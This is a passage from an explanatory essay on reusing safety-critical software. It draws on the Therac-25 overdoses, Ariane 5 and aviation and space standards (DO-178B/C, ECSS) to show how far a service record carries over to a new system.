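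But AECL applied the figure to every kind of software failure, which Leveson and Turner compare to assuming that every part of a car fails equally often. An average also hides how the failure rate depends on the way the machine is used. Once Hager could make the edit fast enough, he could produce Malfunction 54 at will, so one failure in 10,000 hours was far too low an estimate for an operator who typed that fast.

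None of this shows that AECL argued the Therac-25 was safe because the Therac-20 had been. Its quality assurance manager told a customer that programmers had written the two machines' software independently "starting from a common base", and was apparently unaware that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. *System Safety*, a page on the teaching site ComputingCases, states without citing a source that the 1983 analysts assumed the software had no design faults because the earlier programs had run for years without detectable errors. That assumption would fit the 1983 report, but the wording Leveson and Turner quote does not identify the machines used in the field tests.

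To sell the Therac-25 in the US, its manufacturer only had to notify the FDA that the machine was substantially equivalent, in safety and effectiveness, to one already on sale. The comparison did not necessarily involve the Therac-20 or its software.

### A different fault at Yakima

On 17 January 1987 a second patient at Yakima received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died in April from complications of the overdose. The operator had turned the turntable to a third position, in which a mirror and a lamp show where the beam will fall and the machine should never fire.

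During set-up, the program checked the turntable only if a one-byte counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on every pass through the set-up routine, which ran several hundred times per treatment. One byte can hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command when the counter was at zero. The overflow raised no exception, unlike the one on Ariane 5. AECL repaired the fault by setting the variable to the same non-zero value on each pass.

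Neither Leveson and Turner nor Rose reports this fault on the Therac-20, so it is evidence about how AECL wrote and checked software rather than about reuse. Rose says it also caused the Hamilton overdose and the first Yakima overdose. Leveson and Turner are more cautious. They report that an FDA official thought it had probably caused the Hamilton accident, but they see no way to establish which faults caused the first three overdoses.

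### The hardware that AECL added

In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended that AECL add an independent device to verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November, but AECL did not install it. After the Tyler accidents, AECL planned changes to both software and hardware, but it had not yet made them when the second Yakima patient was hurt. An AECL quality assurance manager said the changes would have prevented that overdose.

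In February 1987 the FDA told AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25 and demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. Ed Miller, an FDA official, later pointed out that the machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without an accident. According to Leveson and Turner, Miller concluded that because testing was unlikely to find every error that depended on an operator's exact timing, designers must prevent such errors from having catastrophic results.

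AECL's final plan, in July 1987, corrected the known faults and made more than twenty other software changes. It also added hardware:

- a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse
- a sensor that showed operators the turntable's exact position
- an interlock to ensure that the target and filter were in place for X-rays
- protection against firing with the turntable in the mirror position or between positions

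In the later safety analysis, a consultant inspected the code and found no errors in the parts that controlled scanning and beam energy, but the code was too complex for the consultant to be confident that there were none. AECL therefore added further interlocks for both functions that did not depend on the computer. The Therac-20 had always used independent circuits to monitor scanning.

Yakima's machine also received a monitor that measured the dose in every pulse. Rose reports that in the autumn of 1987 the hospital's physicist, David Judd, and an AECL representative tried to cause an accident by firing the beam into a block of hard plastic. They disconnected the safety devices one at a time, reactivated the cursor key that AECL had told hospitals to disable after the Tyler accidents, and reloaded the old software. The monitor still shut the machine down.

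## What checks show whether a service record carries over?

Investigators had already found the faults when David Judd tried to cause an overdose at Yakima. An engineer who reviews software before it is reused does not know what to look for, and so needs questions that apply to any program. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002) provides a set of these questions, compiled for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as research rather than official policy.

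### Four groups of questions

The handbook starts from DO-178B, the aviation industry's 1992 software standard. That standard defines a service history as a continuous period in which the software runs in a known environment while someone records its successive failures. Ferrell and Ferrell turn the parts of this definition into four groups of questions.

*Problem reporting* concerns whether the log contains the failures that happened. Users who find a way around a fault often stop reporting it, and a supplier may enter a recurring problem only once. Some programs show no message when they fail and carry on with wrong results. If only some customers install a patch, the supplier has two service records, and it can count only those from versions clearly similar to the one it wants to reuse. A supplier may also fix a harmless fault that annoys many customers before a dangerous one that few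 have met.

*Operation* covers what people do with the software: their training, their procedures, the modes they use, and what happens when something goes wrong. The new system should normally use only functions that the old one used. Ferrell and Ferrell imagine a program with 10,000 copies in use, of which only ten run in conditions like the proposed ones. Suppose each copy has run for 1,000 hours without failure. At 95% confidence, all the copies together would support a failure rate below 3 per 10 million hours. The ten copies in similar conditions would support only a rate below 3 per 10,000 hours, a limit one thousand times higher.

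*Computing environment* means the processor, memory, timing, connections and error recovery around the program. According to the handbook, reviewers should distinguish the program's own ability to handle faults from that of the surrounding system. This advice closely fits the Therac-20, although the handbook does not mention that machine.

Checking *time* mostly means choosing the right unit. Some aircraft software runs only during landing, so flight hours overstate how long it has been in use. If landing takes 6 minutes of a three-hour flight, 300,000 flight hours include only 10,000 hours of landing. The period must also be continuous, so that a supplier cannot leave out months with problems. DO-178B did not specify when a change to the software should restart the count.

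Ferrell and Ferrell doubt that such questions would catch every problem. Engineers designed the Patriot air-defence system to track aircraft and to run for hours at a time. In 1991, operators at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, used it against ballistic missiles and left it on for days. Its clock drifted, and it failed to intercept a Scud. Ferrell and Ferrell consider this hard to detect in advance because the mission had changed. That seems too pessimistic, since comparing the longest continuous run in the record with the planned one would have shown that the system had run for only hours but would now run for days. But someone would have had to order a review when the mission changed, even though the software had not.

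### Both accidents under the same questions

The table applies the four groups to Ariane 5 and the Therac-25, using what people knew, or could have learned, before the first failure.

| Questions | System | Known beforehand | What a reviewer could have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem reporting | Ariane 5 | The horizontal bias had never overflowed on an Ariane 4 flight | An analysis that left three variables unprotected, filed away from the code |
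| Problem reporting | Therac-25 | No known injuries on the Therac-20 | Fuses that blew when new students arrived, if hospitals had reported them |
| Operation | Ariane 5 | A new countdown and a new trajectory | Horizontal speed building up five times as fast while alignment still ran |
| Operation | Therac-25 | Operators corrected entries at the keyboard | No evidence about corrections made within 8 seconds |
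| Computing environment | Ariane 5 | Practically the same unit, with an identical backup | A rule that any exception stops the processor, in both units |
| Computing environment | Therac-25 | Software had replaced some of the hardware protection | No independent circuit to stop a beam that the software had set up wrongly |
| Time | Ariane 5 | Years of successful launches | No time at all on an Ariane 5 trajectory |
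| Time | Therac-25 | Thousands of treatments | A count of treatments, not of fast corrections |

For Ariane 5, the questions about operation would have been enough to show that the service record did not carry over, because the project had the rocket's trajectory. Ferrell and Ferrell use the accident as their example of a mismatch that engineers could have found by studying either operation or environment. Answering the questions about time would also have shown how little experience the record contained. The alignment software ran for about 40 seconds of each flight, so a hundred Ariane 4 launches would have given it little more than an hour of use in the air.

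The Therac-25 is a harder case. A reviewer in 1982 could have seen that it lacked the Therac-20's independent circuits, which was reason enough to reject the older machine's injury record as evidence about the software. But the reviewer might not have been able to find the race condition, because the older machine's fuse trips may not have begun by the time AECL designed the new one.

Hindsight also makes the table look easier to fill in than it was, because horizontal speed was one of many quantities that differed between the rockets. In a later report for the FAA, *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) narrow the search. They tell reviewers to compare the product's version, physical connections and active functions, and then the volume, frequency and range of the data it exchanges with the rest of the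 system. A check on range leads to Ariane 5's horizontal speed. A check on frequency might have led someone to ask how quickly a Therac operator could send corrections, although that check was meant for data links, not an operator's typing.

If the active functions differ, Mutuel and colleagues allow a supplier to claim the service record for the modes both systems share, or to cover the differences with design data and tests. Otherwise, the supplier should drop the claim and test extensively.

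Even a record that passes every check covers only part of what aviation regulators want to know. DO-178B set 66 objectives in six areas for the most critical software. According to Ferrell and Ferrell, a service history is relevant to two of those areas, verification and the control of versions and problems. It cannot show how well the developers planned or designed the program. Ferrell and Ferrell add that normal service is least likely to exercise the code that handles errors. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on the accidents, Leveson (2017) suspects that this code contains many, perhaps most, of the errors in working software.

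### What the aviation rules require

The FAA's current guidance is the circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). It describes one acceptable way to meet the regulations and is not mandatory. In it, the FAA recognises DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011. The European counterpart is *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA.

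A company that wants to reuse software approved under an older version of the standard must first examine the software's history in earlier installations. If that history includes safety-related difficulties, or open problem reports that could affect safety in the new installation, the company must plan how to resolve them. It must also check that the developers worked to a high enough *software level*. These levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. If the software passes and needs no changes, the original approval may serve for the new system. If it needs changes, the company must analyse their effects and repeat any verification the analysis shows is needed.

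These steps favour leaving code alone. Ariane 4's guidance software might well have passed them, because it had no history of safety problems and the project team did not want to modify it. Someone would still have had to compare the Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 trajectories as part of the safety assessment of the whole rocket.

Other software has a long history but lacks the development evidence that DO-178C demands. For this case the standard lists service history as an "alternative method", which the company must agree with the regulator. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the revision, describes what the company has to show:

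- The record is relevant. It uses a suitable unit, such as flight hours for software that runs continuously or the number of demands for landing-gear software, and it accounts for changes to the software and for code that was inactive throughout.
- The record is long enough. The standard sets no number, but a company that claims more credit needs more history.
- The problem reports are detailed enough to reveal safety problems and weaknesses in the development process.

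The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, says the revision drew on FAA research. It advises them to bring in technical specialists whenever a company relies on service history.

Few companies seem to have tried. Mutuel and colleagues, who worked for the equipment maker Thales Avionics, reported in 2016 that certification projects were not considering software service history, and were considering the service experience of electronic hardware only at level D. Most paths through their own detailed checklist also ended in rejection. They therefore proposed a simpler scheme that sets a minimum service record for each level and requires a more detailed system description for more critical levels.

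| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Proposed minimum record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 1 million flight hours |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 10,000 flight hours |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 100 flight hours |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 flight hour |

The records look far too short for the probabilities beside them because the minimum also depends on how much the reused part contributes to the dangerous condition. Mutuel and colleagues calculate the minimum as C/P, where C is that contribution and P is the allowed probability. The four figures in the table all follow if C is one in a thousand, which means the rest of the aircraft has to keep 999 of every 1,000 failures of the part from becoming dangerous.

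C therefore plays the same role as q, the chance that the Therac-20's protection would fail when the software set up a dangerous beam. Without that protection, C rises to 1, and the record needed for level A grows from 1 million hours to 1 billion. Anyone who uses the table needs evidence for C in the new system, which the old record cannot provide.

The scheme has other weaknesses. A million hours without failure gives only 63% confidence that the part fails less than once in a million hours, and 95% confidence would take 3 million hours. The allowed probabilities come from rules for random failures, and the paper assumes that design faults are equally common because no statistics were available to show otherwise. The paper calls for more research on the minimum periods, and its figures are not FAA policy.

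More guidance is coming, but service history may be covered in a separate report. In June 2025, the FAA (2025) listed DO-395, a planned addition to the standard, as covering commercial software, open-source software and service history. By March 2026, the title given by RTCA (2026), which publishes the standard, mentioned only commercial and open-source software. *WG-117 SG-2*, a page from RTCA's European partner, EUROCAE, lists a separate draft report on service history.

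### How much credit survives a change

When the old and new conditions are similar but not identical, or the supplier has changed a few lines of code, the service record still seems to justify some confidence, but less than before. Elementary probability gives a lower bound on how much remains.

Take a program with 10,000 clean runs, which support 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 3 runs in 10,000. A reviewer studies the change and is 90% sure that the program will fail no more often in the new system than in the old. If both beliefs are true, the old limit still holds. There is a 5% chance that the first is false and a 10% chance that the second is, so the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed 15%. The reviewer can be at least 85% sure of the limit in the new system. (This treats the 95% as a probability, which strictly requires an assumption about what the reviewer believed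 before seeing the record.)

A longer record hardly helps, because it doesn't reduce the doubt about the change. Even if a million clean runs removed all doubt about the old system, the floor would rise only to 90%.

Tests in the new conditions can reduce that doubt. Suppose that, if the reviewer is wrong, the program now fails on a fraction f of runs, and that otherwise it is practically certain to pass. After n clean and independent test runs, the 10% doubt becomes

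0.1(1 − f)ⁿ / [0.1(1 − f)ⁿ + 0.9].

If f is one in a hundred, 300 clean runs cut the doubt from 10% to about 0.5%, and the floor rises to 94.5%. If f is one in a thousand, they leave the doubt at 7.6%. If the program fails every time, as Ariane 5's guidance software did on that trajectory, the first run exposes the problem. A short test in the right conditions is therefore a good way to find gross mismatches, but it can easily miss subtle ones.

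The weak point is the reviewer's 90%, a judgement that no measurement supports. Leveson rejects such calculations for software, arguing that anyone who knew enough about a flaw to calculate its probability would know enough to fix it. Leveson also reports that in every software-related accident they had studied over 30 years, managers had believed, because of a risk assessment, that such an accident could not happen. Leveson's alternative is the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and bars predicted probabilities. The navy lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began, but none covered by the programme in the 54 years after.

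The objection applies strongly to invented numbers such as AECL's, but less to the calculation above, which shows that the old record cannot resolve a doubt about the change and does not estimate the probability of any particular flaw. The submarine programme is also indirect evidence, because it mainly covers keeping water out of the hull and getting the boat back to the surface.

### Test, protect or rewrite

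Once a reviewer finds a mismatch, engineers can test the old software under the new conditions, add protection that does not depend on that software, or write a new program.

Testing works best when someone can name the difference between the old use and the new one and reproduce it. Engineers could have done both for Ariane 5, and a simulated flight would have cost little compared with a rocket. At Tyler, AECL's engineers had the machine but did not know that typing speed mattered. If they had suspected it, they could have written a script that changed the mode at different moments during the 8-second set-up, which might have found the fault in a few dozen runs.

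Independent protection can guard against a fault that nobody has identified. Ferrell and Ferrell list several forms. A *wrapper* is a layer of software around the old program that blocks functions the new system does not need and rejects values outside the permitted range. A monitor checks whether the results are plausible, and a *watchdog timer* reacts when a program stops responding. Ferrell and Ferrell warn that these additions can make a system more complex and therefore less safe.

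How well protection works also depends on whether the system has a safe state. A radiation machine can switch off its beam, so a simple circuit can protect the patient from faults that nobody has found. A rocket cannot stop in flight, so protection for Ariane 5 had to keep usable guidance data flowing. A wrapper that switched off the alignment function at lift-off could have done that, but its designers would first have had to notice that the function was unnecessary in flight.

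According to Leveson, engineers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, and software often controlled the hardware backups that remained. A backup controlled by software may fail together with the program it backs up. Even an independent backup should log each time it acts, or it will hide the program's failures, as the Therac-20's circuits did.

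Leveson and Turner argued in 1993 that reuse can lead to awkward and dangerous designs, and that rewriting the whole program to make it clean and simple may often be safer. Leveson's retrospective supports part of this. In it, she describes many software designs as needlessly complex and says the belief that reused software is safer is unjustified, because safety is a property of the system, not the program.

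The case for leaving working code alone is that a rewrite discards the evidence from past use and can introduce new faults. A rewrite may have introduced the counter fault behind the second Yakima overdose. Rewriting also doesn't supply missing information. Leveson says that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Her article gives no count, and the Therac-25's known faults were largely coding errors. But Ariane 5 did fail because of flawed requirements, and its programmers would still have lacked the trajectory if they had rewritten the code.

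Rewriting reused software discards its service record, and the loss is greater when more of that record applies to the new system. Ariane 4's record was almost no evidence that the alignment function would work after lift-off on Ariane 5, though it may have been good evidence for the code that read the gyroscopes. That favours removing or disabling the part that does not fit and keeping the rest, as the Ariane programme did after the accident. A full rewrite makes more sense when nobody can separate the parts or understand them well enough to check them. That was an argument for rewriting the Therac-25's code, but the interlocks that AECL added protected patients sooner than a rewrite would have.

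ECSS's *Reuse of existing software* (2011) gives European space projects guidance on these choices, for launchers as well as satellites. ESA, national space agencies and industry set common standards through ECSS. Engineers following the guidance start with the new project's requirements, look for gaps between them and the existing software, and derive further requirements from what they find. They assess the candidates only after this, then choose one, adapt it and qualify it. They document the analysis in a *software reuse file*, which forms part of the design justification. They must also ensure that any code they deactivate cannot harm the rest of the system.

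ECSS lists service history as one technique for qualifying reused software, alongside testing, reverse engineering and changes to the hardware design. Following the procedure would have led engineers to question alignment, which Ariane 5 had no requirement to run in flight. It would have helped less in finding the overflow, because engineers check for gaps against the requirements they have, and the Ariane 5 partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the requirements.
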